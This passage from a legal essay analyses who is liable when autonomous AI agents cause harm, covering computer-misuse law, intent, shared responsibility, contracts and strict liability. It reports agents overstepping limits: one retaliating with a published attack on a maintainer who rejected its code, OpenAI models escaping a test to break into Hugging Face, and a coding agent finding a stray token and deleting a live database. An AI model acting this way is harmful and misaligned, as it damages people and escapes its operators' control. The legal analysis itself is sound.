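English law has a similar gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Nobody has tested how these requirements apply to a person who runs an autonomous agent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly.

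Prosecutors have shown little sign of interpreting the existing offences more broadly. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported in October that California's Attorney General had opened an inquiry into OpenAI's break-ins, but that no one had brought criminal charges. Techdirt suggests that the limited damage also made charges unlikely. In June, before the break-ins, President Trump signed an order telling the US Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases against people who use AI, but the order cannot remove the need to prove intent. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, thinks Congress may have to act, and Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents.

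Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to use the CFAA, new federal laws or the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC can generally act against an unfair practice without proving intent, but it would be of little use against a hobbyist because its powers are mainly over commerce.

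If an unsupervised coding agent broke into a shared project's server to get its fix accepted, the maintainers would probably find it easier to prove that the operator had been careless than that the operator had hacked the server.

### What people do when they can leave the details to a machine

The MJ Rathbun operator's main excuse is that they never asked for an attack. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives a reason to treat that kind of excuse with caution. Its 13 experiments tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

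In the basic task, participants rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported their own rolls. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, which they controlled by writing a rule for each number, choosing the examples it would learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

| Who reported the roll, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
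|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal the participant set | 12 to 16% |

Participants who wrote a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" had to spell out the lie, while those who set the goal towards profit could get the same money without doing so. People cheated more when the method of delegating was vaguer. Some may have thought less about what "profit" would involve, but that is also a danger of delegating through vague goals.

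In the experiments, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out completely dishonest instructions. A specific ban on cheating restrained the models better than a general reminder to behave well. The MJ Rathbun file had only a general rule against being an asshole.

These results undermine the assumption that someone who gave no bad instruction had no bad wish, but they do not show that the MJ Rathbun operator wanted an attack. The participants knew that cheating would pay, while the operator had no obvious reason to want a volunteer insulted. American criminal law treats "wilful blindness" as knowledge only if the defendant believed that a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Vague instructions alone fall well short of that standard. The experiments better support rules that give less weight to the operator's private wishes, which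 outsiders can rarely discover and which a vague goal makes easy to hide.

### Proposals for replacing the missing intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should apply objective standards to AI, as negligence law does. They reason that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI for work that would be unlawful if they did it themselves. The law could instead presume that those responsible for an AI intended its reasonably foreseeable consequences, or require them to take reasonable care to reduce the risk. Either standard would apply to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system.

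Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. The actual malice rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public issues. A program cannot be afraid, so they see no reason for the rule to protect it, and they compare a model that defames people to a defective product. The argument works well for a company whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, but it is less convincing for an individual who uses an agent to publish political commentary, because that person can be frightened into silence. Their proposal also makes foreseeability more important, so it would bring back the arguments about how precisely the MJ Rathbun operator had to anticipate the attack. Applying the proposal to hacking would require legislation, since a court cannot convict someone of an intentional crime for being unreasonable.

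Daniel Gervais and John Nay would keep the concept of intent and apply it differently. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise their Stanford paper, which calls AI systems "phantom agents" because they act in the world but do not exist as legal subjects. Gervais and Nay point out that courts never observe intent directly. They infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a developer, an operator or another human party, without making the AI a legal person. They suggest five factors:

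- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system's actions went beyond what a human directed.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design encouraged people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- **Deployment context:** whether the setting was high-risk or the users were vulnerable.

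MJ Rathbun would score highly on the first two factors, since it went well beyond fixing bugs and responded to a refusal by researching the person who had refused. It did little to win Shambaugh's trust, and a volunteer software project is not an especially dangerous setting. The factors give a court some basis for calling the attack intentional, but help less in deciding whose intention it was. The more initiative the agent showed, the more deliberate its conduct looks, and the weaker its connection to what the operator wanted. Lee and colleagues recommend using the factors to organise evidence, and note that no court has adopted them as a test.

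Mukherjee and Chang try to make that connection through "operational agency", which examines how the system worked. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph linking the AI systems to the people who built, adapted, deployed and used them, and use it to trace each person's contribution. Like Gervais and Nay, they reject legal personhood for AI, which they fear would give the humans involved a new way to avoid responsibility. Idaho and Utah have ruled out AI personhood by statute.

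The danger is that courts may come to treat a proxy for intent as intent itself. An agent can pursue a goal that none of the people around it had, as MJ Rathbun apparently did, so evidence of the agent's goal is not evidence of the operator's. That objection is strongest in criminal cases, where a conviction is supposed to mean that the defendant had a guilty mind. Examining safety features would be more useful in a civil claim, because it concerns choices that a person made. The MJ Rathbun operator isolated the agent from their own data and gave it no way to hold posts for approval. A court could weigh those choices without deciding what the agent's goal was.

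## Dividing responsibility among operators, providers and those harmed

When an agent does harm, more than one person or company may have been careless, and a court has to divide the loss among them. Lawyers usually start from the idea that responsibility follows control, so each party should take the precautions within its power and answer for the harm if it doesn't. One reason is fairness. GitHub had no part in writing MJ Rathbun's personality file, so it would be odd to blame GitHub for the wording. Another is prevention, because making people pay for harm they could not have affected will not stop the next incident. The IMDA group would also consider access to information, since the power to stop an agent is little use to a company that cannot tell what the agent is doing.

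Control helps a court decide what reasonable care required of each defendant, and later how large each share of responsibility should be, though it is not itself a legal rule. Looking only at the control a party had at the moment of harm can mislead, because the party may have given control away earlier. An operator who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me" has less control afterwards, and a company that publishes its model for download can no longer cut off a customer who abuses it. If responsibility depended only on remaining control, the easiest way to avoid it would be to give up control. A court should therefore look at the control each party had when it made its choices, including the choice to give some up.

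### What each party controls

The IMDA group's table lists the parties behind an agent, what each controls and where each might go wrong. The version below adapts it to the roles in a shared project. The rows for the host platform and the project apply the same method to roles the original covers only loosely.

| Party | What it controls | Precautions this implies | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
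| Model provider | Training, safety tests, built-in limits on what the model produces | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful tasks; disclose known weaknesses | What the operator will ask for, which tools the agent will have, whom it will affect |
| Framework provider | How the model's output becomes action; default permissions and approval steps | Safe defaults, a way to hold risky actions, alerts when something fails | Which model, accounts and goals the operator will choose |
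| Tool provider | What a tool does, who can use it and how often | Narrow permissions, limits on destructive commands | Why the agent is using the tool |
| Operator | Goals, accounts, permissions, monitoring, the off switch | Give the agent only the access it needs, review risky actions, step in when something goes wrong | How the provider trained the model, or exactly what it will do in a new situation |
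| Host platform | Accounts, access keys, storage, removal of content | Make destructive actions reversible, respond to complaints | Whether a command comes from a person or an agent, or whether a post is true |
| Project | Its contribution rules and who can change the official version | Review code before merging it, limit access, keep backups | Who runs an agent and what its instructions are |

Members of the group disagreed about who should bear most of the responsibility. Some thought that model providers should only have to address general risks, such as invented facts, bias, leaked data and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. One model can have thousands of uses, and nobody can test them all. An agent also combines the model with memory, tools and outside systems that the provider has never seen working together. Whoever chooses a particular use is better placed to see its dangers.

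Other members replied that the provider has the most control over how the model behaves. If a model tends to work around obstacles, the operator can't retrain it and can only add instructions and restrictions. The provider may also have seen this tendency in its own tests, and if so, it should at least tell the people who build on the model.

These arguments apply to different failures, so they conflict less than they seem to. A tendency to bypass approval steps will show up in many uses, so it makes sense to expect the provider to reduce or disclose it. But if an operator leaves the password to a live database where the agent can find it, the provider could not have known. The arguments do conflict over general-purpose agents sold to the public. Their users have no special knowledge of the dangers, so there may be nobody downstream better placed to prevent harm than the companies that made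 the agent.

The UKJT separates misuse from autonomous action. Pinsent Masons quotes its view that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" before a developer is liable for somebody else's misuse. But a developer is more likely to be liable for harm when its system can do more without human input. A coding agent is both general-purpose and autonomous, so liability depends largely on whether a court treats the harm as misuse or autonomous action. If the MJ Rathbun operator ordered the attack, the model provider could call it misuse. If the agent acted alone, the provider would have to show that it had been careful or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of act.

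### Alice and the cloud provider

The IMDA group tested the method on its imaginary case, in which Alice's assistant, supplied by company Y, broke into cloud provider Z to fetch her details and book her a place in a class. Z lost money through extra downtime, and some of its other customers suffered identity theft. The group considered what each party could reasonably have done.

If the model developer trained the model to follow instructions, built in limits against illegal acts, and told Y where those limits tend to fail, one failure does not prove that the developer was careless, because no known method makes a model obey every time.

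The tool provider supplied the software that turned the model's choices into clicks and keystrokes, and that software worked properly. The provider could perhaps have blocked the agent from a website already known to be harmful. If the agent went through ordinary pages, the software had little information to distinguish a break-in from normal use, such as making a booking.

Y could have tested how reliably the assistant followed instructions, given Alice a way to approve its actions, and warned her about the remaining risks. Its terms did ban illegal uses and warn that the assistant might do unexpected things, and terms for a product that people can use for almost anything are hard to make much more specific. Y's weakest point is that Alice's request to approve actions was only text in a prompt. Software that paused any attempt to enter a system she had not linked would have protected Z better,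 but whether Y was careless to leave it out depends on how well such software could recognise a break-in and what it would have cost.

Alice did more than most people would. She put a spending limit on her card details, and with every new task she told the assistant to ask before taking sensitive or high-impact actions, giving the example of opening sensitive data she had not authorised. She would have had to stay up until midnight to watch it, and then she would not have needed it to book the class.

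Z had industry-standard security, and its service agreement allowed for the maintenance. Its customers controlled nothing except where they kept their documents.

It is quite possible that everybody took reasonable care, in which case negligence law would compensate nobody, and the loss would stay with Z and with people who had never heard of Alice. Even if one of the companies had been careless, the victims would have to prove which one, mostly from technical records that the companies hold. Some members of the group thought courts could handle this as they do other complicated cases, while others thought the imbalance of information was far greater than in those cases.

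With a popular product, the situation in which nobody is at fault may not last long. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads the assistant to attempt a break-in, and Y's safeguards stop 99 per cent of these attempts. One task in a million then ends in a break-in. If 100,000 users each set ten tasks a day, there will be about one break-in a day. Y might reasonably call the first a surprise. If it knew of several and changed nothing, it would be careless, but this would not help the first few victims.

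### Who controlled what in the matplotlib case

Under this method, most of the responsibility in the MJ Rathbun case falls on the operator, who chose the agent's goals, accounts and level of supervision, and could have deleted the post or switched the agent off at any time. The other parties are harder to assess, partly because the operator rotated between models from several companies. One company's model might have handled the rejected code, another's the search through Shambaugh's past work, and another's the essay. Looking up someone's public contributions is ordinary research, and a provider that saw only that step would have had no reason to object.

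The provider whose model wrote the essay has less of an excuse, because it didn't need the rest of the record to recognise a 1,100-word attack on a named volunteer. But even a careful provider's safeguards can miss one harmful text, and nobody has established which provider this was.

Rotation strengthens the case for holding the operator responsible. The operator may have had an innocent reason for it, such as price or usage limits, but it left the full record only on the operator's own machine. It is fair to expect closer monitoring from an operator whose setup prevents anyone else from seeing the pattern.

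OpenClaw's developers controlled the default settings. A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post, who was promoting his own agent software, wrote that his software would have held the attack as a queued draft until the operator approved it. A safer default was therefore possible, but it might not have changed the outcome. OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can remove a restriction, and an operator who did not want to be asked questions might well have turned off an approval step.

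The developers give OpenClaw away under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that disclaims all warranties and liability. Giving something away does not excuse carelessness towards strangers, although it may affect how much care a court thinks reasonable. A good reason not to demand too much is that Matplotlib is also free software offered "as is", and a rule that made people who write free code pay for whatever others did with it would fall on volunteers like Shambaugh.

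GitHub could not have checked every page on its service in advance, but it could have removed this one after a complaint. Any responsibility it has would therefore begin only after a complaint. On the public evidence, nearly all the responsibility belongs to the operator, though that could change if logs showed that a provider had ignored a known weakness in its model.

### The PocketOS deletion

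Responsibility is harder to divide for an accident in April 2026. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

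*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's database. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway one command, and the database was gone in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

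The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS, the operator, had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Crane says in his defence that Railway never warned him how powerful it was, and that every Railway token had full access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed the second claim in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. A user called sungkhum raised the matter on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One user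 replied that customers should be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file, while others wanted narrower tokens.

Railway also controlled how deletion worked. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent by a program took effect at once. The danger was not new or unique to AI. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the same forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this type of command was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

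Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane complained that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared together. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and the agent's command made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, so another copy evidently existed. Nobody could tell Crane that during the first 30 hours, when his customers most needed the data.

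Finally, the agent acted without asking. Crane had paid for what he considered the best model available and had given it written safety rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git commands", which act on stored code, so it did not literally cover the deletion. A sensible employee would have seen that it applied to deleting a database as well. But the incident also shows that a written rule offers little protection when the agent has a working token.

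Causation is fairly easy to establish. If PocketOS had protected the token, Railway had delayed the deletion or the agent had asked first, the company would probably have kept its data. Each failure was therefore a but-for cause, and the doctrine of material contribution is not needed. Comparing the failures is harder. PocketOS could have searched its files for stray tokens and kept its own copy of the data. Railway already offered the 48-hour delay on its website and extended it to programs within days of the accident, so the precaution was probably easy to provide. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but the delay on the website existed before the accident. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's post as admitting some culpability, which seems right.

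It is harder to find fault with Anysphere and Anthropic. Crane says that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and a company that advertises protection gives its customers a reason to rely on it. A model provider should test whether its models tend to go looking for credentials. But one bad decision does not show that Anthropic failed to test, and a court would need to know how often the model did this and what the company had found.

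### When one party cannot pay

After a court divides responsibility, the outcome still depends heavily on whether each party can pay. In England and Singapore, parties whose wrongs together cause a single harm are usually jointly and severally liable. The victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, but never more than the total. Whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the others. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that uses a defective diagnostic tool. The trust must compensate the patient, but may recover part of the compensation from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

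Under proportionate liability, which Americans often call several liability, each party pays only its own share. Many American states use this rule for at least some claims. A few systems use reallocation, in which the remaining parties at fault, including a victim who was partly at fault, divide the share of anyone who cannot pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent destroys a project's records, causing a loss of $100,000. A court holds the operator 60 per cent responsible, the model provider 20 per cent, the host platform 10 per cent, and the project itself 10 per cent because it carelessly kept no backups. The operator, however, has no money to pay its $60,000 share.

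| Rule | Model provider pays | Host platform pays | Project is left with a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Proportionate | $20,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Reallocation | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the project could collect $90,000 from the model provider alone. The provider could then claim $30,000 from the host, because the provider was twice as responsible, but its claim against the operator would be worthless. Under proportionate liability, the project would bear the operator's entire $60,000 share on top of its own $10,000. Reallocation would divide that $60,000 among the provider, the host and the project in the ratio 20:10:10, so the provider would take on another $30,000 and the host and the project $15,000 each.

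The case for making a provider with a fifth of the responsibility pay three-fifths of the loss is that somebody has to bear the operator's share, and the project had even less to do with the loss than the provider did. The provider had also accepted the operator as a customer, or at least could have set conditions, whereas the project never chose to deal with the operator. The result may still seem unfair, and companies object that joint and several liability encourages claimants to pursue whoever is richest. The case is also weaker against free software developers, who may not know who their users are.

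The IMDA group worried that contribution claims would take a long time because of the technical evidence. Under joint and several liability, the companies can argue about their shares after the victim has been paid, but under proportionate liability the victim has to wait because the payment depends on those shares.

Some American states combine the rules. In Texas, a defendant generally becomes liable for the whole loss only if it is more than 50 per cent responsible. In the example, only the operator passes that threshold, and it has no money, so the project would again be left with $70,000. For many injury claims, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic loss but only proportionately liable for non-economic loss, which by statute includes injury to reputation. Where that rule applies, a project with a repair bill would be better protected than a volunteer whose reputation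 an agent had damaged.

All of these rules require at least one other party that was at fault and can pay. In the matplotlib case, there is good evidence of carelessness only against the operator. Shambaugh bears the whole loss under any of these rules if he can't identify the operator or the operator has no money.

### Contracts and disclaimers

A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. The IMDA group, for example, imagined a company whose agents buy goods all week but whose staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could agree with its suppliers that it may reverse any purchase within seven days. This would be sensible because the suppliers would know the risk in advance and could charge for it.

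The stronger party usually writes the terms. The group feared that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the whole risk with the end user, who understands it least.

Anysphere tries to shift much of the risk to customers through its *Terms of Service*. Under the version online in September 2026, which may differ from the one in force in April, customers who allow automatic code execution in Cursor assume all the risks, including data loss. Anysphere excludes liability for lost profits and limits its total liability to the customer's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $200 a month could therefore recover at most $1,200, even if the agent destroyed the business. Customers must also cover Anysphere's losses from claims arising from their misuse of the service. Larger companies can negotiate a separate agreement.

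A company in PocketOS's position may be liable to its customers but unable to recover most of the cost from its suppliers, because the suppliers' terms limit their liability. The company's contracts with its customers may limit its own liability too. American courts often enforce such limits between businesses. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes, and allows it to exclude other negligence liability only as far as is reasonable. Singapore has a similar Act with the same name.

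Under the doctrine of privity, a contract generally imposes obligations only on the people who made it, so none of these terms binds anyone else. Y's terms make Alice responsible for whatever the assistant does, but Z's other customers never agreed to them and could still sue Y if it was careless. Similarly, OpenClaw's licence does not prevent Shambaugh from suing its developers, because he never accepted it. The limit in Anysphere's terms would not bind a car-rental firm either, but the firm's loss is purely financial, and negligence law often does not cover such losses.

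The IMDA group suggested that a disclaimer might still affect whether a duty of care exists or how far it extends. This makes sense when the claimant has read the disclaimer and could act on it. It would be odd if Y could reduce its duty to strangers by sending a message to Alice. A warning is more useful to Y if it helps prevent the harm. For example, Y could tell users that the assistant sometimes ignores requests for approval and that they should not link it to sensitive accounts. Alice can't act on a general statement that agents can be unpredictable.

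Contracts can still decide who pays in the end. If Y compensated Z's customers, it might rely on its terms to claim the money back from Alice. Rules on unfair consumer terms might protect her, but such a clause could well be enforceable between businesses. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that a contract can also limit or prevent a contribution claim.

### What the people harmed should have done

A victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages. English lawyers call this contributory negligence, and the UKJT sees no reason why it should not apply to AI. According to Pinsent Masons, the reduction depends on how much the victim was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. Contributory negligence is never a complete defence in England. Most American states also reduce the damages, but many bar the claim if the victim was mainly to blame, and a few, including Virginia and Maryland,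 still bar claims by victims who were even slightly careless.

The UKJT's examples mostly concern people who use AI. Mishcon de Reya describes one in which a driver follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. Others involve users who disregard a system's warnings or fail to intervene when errors first appear. Courts will expect more from some users than others, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that a non-commercial user is less likely to lose damages than a commercial one.

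A court would probably reduce PocketOS's damages if it sued Railway. PocketOS is a software company, it left the token in a file, and by Crane's own account Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Crane could reply that the warning was hard to find. The car-rental firms and their customers had no control over any of this, so a court would have no reason to reduce their damages.

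Shared projects raise a different problem because agents they never chose to use may harm them. The IMDA group considered whether a business like Z should take special precautions against agents, such as using puzzles to keep out automated visitors. It did not settle the question, but thought the answer might depend on whether the business knew about or wanted visits from agents, and might change as agents become more common.

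Reasonable precautions for an open-source project would mostly be the ones it needs against careless or hostile people: limiting who can change the official version, reviewing code before merging it, and keeping copies of anything it can't replace. A maintainer who merged an agent's code unread could be partly responsible for the damage. But expecting volunteers to defend against every agent would be unreasonable, and some defences could backfire. One commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post proposed charging agents the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin for each pull request, and another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody.

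Shambaugh's refusal was one of the causes of the attack, but it was not contributory negligence, because a victim loses damages only for failing to take reasonable care. Matplotlib had no duty to accept anyone's code, and closing the pull request was an ordinary way to apply its rules. Refusing an agent's code would be reasonable even if a maintainer could predict that the agent would retaliate. Otherwise an operator could reduce the compensation owed to maintainers by making the agent more threatening, and projects would have a financial reason to accept code from the worst-behaved agents.

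The operator might argue instead that Shambaugh increased the damage by writing about the attack and drawing attention to it. Victims must take reasonable steps to limit their losses, but answering a public accusation is usually one of those steps. Shambaugh estimated that the readers who sided with the agent were generally those who had not seen his account.

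## Strict liability, new statutes and insurance

When Alice's assistant broke into a cloud provider while she slept, everyone involved may have taken reasonable care. If so, negligence law would leave the loss with the provider and its customers. Strict liability would move it to whoever made or ran the agent, because the victims would not have to prove carelessness. Some American proposals take this approach, and a European directive that applies from 9 December 2026 does so within limits. None of them ensures that a defendant can pay, which usually requires insurance.

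### How much care and how many agents

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Strict liability and negligence both encourage people to be careful. But under negligence, people who take reasonable care don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have no reason to limit how much of the activity they do. Strict liability gives them that reason by making them pay for those accidents too.

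The illustrative figures for reading an agent's posts can show the difference. Reading one agent's posts costs $20 a day and cuts the expected loss from $40 to $10 if the operator catches three-quarters of the harmful posts. Suppose the first agent is worth $60 a day to its operator and each further agent is worth less.

| Agent | Worth to the operator per day | Operator's cost under negligence (reading) | Operator's cost under strict liability (reading plus remaining harm) |
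|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | $20 | $30 |
| Second | $35 | $20 | $30 |
| Third | $25 | $20 | $30 |
| Fourth | $15 | $20 | $30 |

Under negligence, the operator reads all the posts and runs three agents. The third agent brings in $25 a day but costs the operator and the people it harms a total of $30, so it should not be running. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it runs only two agents. It still reads the posts, because $20 of reading saves $30 in damages. A court applying negligence could in theory find it careless to run the third agent, but it would have to know what each agent was worth, and courts hardly ever ask about that.

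Shavell also found that under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have no reason to expose themselves to the risk less often. This weakness matters for cyclists exposed to cars, but much less for maintainers. Their main ways to reduce exposure are accepting fewer agents or giving up volunteering, and the law should not encourage either.

A better objection is that the operator may not receive all the benefits. If the third agent also fixes bugs worth $20 a day to matplotlib's users, it is worth $45 in total and ought to run, but a strictly liable operator would still switch it off. The argument for strict liability is therefore weaker for agents that do useful unpaid work than for agents that mainly benefit their owners.

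### Defendants who cannot pay

All this assumes that the operator can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that liability gives people too little reason to take care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. If a post has the same one-in-10,000 chance of doing $20,000 of damage, but the operator's entire savings are $5,000, the most they can lose is $5,000. Each unread post then costs them 50 cents on average, while reading it costs $1, so an operator who thinks only about money won't read it under either rule.

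Strict liability is in fact slightly worse at making people of modest means careful. Under negligence, reading the posts removes the operator's liability altogether, so it is worth doing for anyone with more than $10,000 to lose. Under strict liability, reading removes only three-quarters of the expected liability, and the threshold rises to about $13,300. (Most people have other reasons to be careful, including conscience, but the law's financial threat adds little to those reasons for someone with nothing.)

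Anonymity has a similar effect. An operator with $20,000 who thinks they have a one in five chance of being found expects to pay 40 cents per unread post. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and may also have had little money.

One option is to make the model provider strictly liable, since it is easier to find than the operator and usually richer. The provider would add the expected damages to its prices, and operators would run fewer agents. But if the provider can't tell careful operators from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, so neither has a reason to improve. And a developer that gives its model away can't pass on the expected damages through its prices. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model that somebody else hosts, and the agent harms another company. The economic argument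 doesn't clearly settle this, because the company best able to pay may have the least control.

### Objections and compromises

Members of the IMDA group worried that strict liability would expose companies to open-ended claims. An agent with a web browser can do almost anything, and one fault may appear in every copy. The usual reply is that the losses occur under either rule, and without strict liability strangers bear them. This is fair, but a company facing a small chance of bankruptcy may withdraw a very beneficial product.

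The group also warned that users might become careless if providers always paid. This is an argument against making only the provider liable. A court can reduce the damages awarded to a careless user, and can let the provider recover money from a user whose carelessness hurt somebody else. Strict liability for operators would give them more reason to be careful than they have now.

Another objection was that strict liability treats careful and careless firms alike, but it does so only after an accident. Over time the careful firm has fewer accidents and pays less. In the example above, it pays $10 a day for each agent, while the careless firm pays $40. The objection is stronger for rare disasters, because even a reckless firm may go years without one. Under strict liability, a court also need not find publicly that somebody behaved badly, and victims sometimes want that finding more than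 the money.

In October 2020, the European Parliament sent the European Commission a draft law that combined several compromises. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance. The draft capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm. Operators of all other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had taken care, for instance by choosing a suitable system and monitoring it. They could not have argued in their defence that the system had acted autonomously.

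Each compromise has a drawback. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but leaves the victims of the worst accidents undercompensated. A list of high-risk uses leaves out harm from ordinary ones, such as tidying up plotting code, which nobody would have listed. The reversed burden of proof seems the most promising of these for shared projects, because only the operator has the logs. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to prove that they monitored the agent, which by their own account they hardly did. Shambaugh might still have recovered nothing, because the Parliament's draft covered non-material harm only if it led to a verifiable economic loss. A reversed burden also wouldn't help the victims of Alice's assistant if every company could prove that it had been careful.

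The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes a narrower compromise. Its model bill would make the developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and would exempt startups, university researchers, deployers and end users. That avoids most of the objections above, but the bill would not cover any of the incidents in which an agent has so far harmed a shared project.

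### Escaped water, animals and explosives

Courts have long held people strictly liable for harm done by dangerous things, and lawyers have tried to fit AI agents into most of the old categories. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir burst into disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held him liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the rule from this case, someone who makes a non-natural use of their land by bringing onto it something likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage if it does escape.

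English judges have confined this rule to land. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated it as a branch of nuisance, which protects people's rights in their property, and limited it to exceptionally dangerous uses. The OpenAI models that got out of a closed test and broke into Hugging Face seem to fit the rule's description of an escape, but they did not harm Hugging Face's land. The rule suits MJ Rathbun even less, because that agent never escaped. Its operator gave it accounts and sent it out to deal with strangers.

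The law on animals looks more adaptable, since an animal acts by itself and its keeper pays for the harm. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does. A dog's keeper is strictly liable in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on whether the keeper knew of the dog's dangerous characteristics. The traditional American rule is similar, although many states now make owners liable for a dog's first bite.

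In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how much control a responsible party has over them. He developed the scheme with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, and uses the matplotlib agent as one of his examples.

| | A responsible party controls it | Nobody controls it |
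|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the matplotlib agent |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

The grid is useful because it separates how dangerous an agent is from how easily its owner can be traced. People tend to confuse the two, but an agent's danger doesn't determine whether its owner can be found. Weinstock also points out that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so an operator can make a harmless agent dangerous by giving it a bank password.

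I would put the matplotlib agent in a different box, however, if the columns are meant to decide who pays.

 

Weinstock describes the agent as having no owner, but its operator had been sending it messages all along and later shut it down. Nobody could find the operator for a week, which makes the agent more like a dog without a collar than a fox. The difference affects liability, because the victim of a wild fox has nobody to sue, while the owner of a lost dog is still liable once found. Weinstock's stray dog category, for agents that people start and then forget, is a closer match.

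Animal law's approach to knowledge could also suit AI agents better than it first seems. An owner learns about one dog at a time, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, so what one of them does is evidence about the rest. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed about the break-ins, similarly argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this.

The comparison with animals fails because the kind of harm is different. Animal cases are about bites, kicks and trampled crops. To compensate Shambaugh by analogy with a dog bite, a court would have to extend the rule from physical harm to words, where defamation law already has its own defences.

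Weinstock suggests that the law may one day need something like incorporation for agents that really have no owner, so that people can sue the agents themselves. But an agent with no assets could not pay damages unless the law also required it to hold money or insurance.

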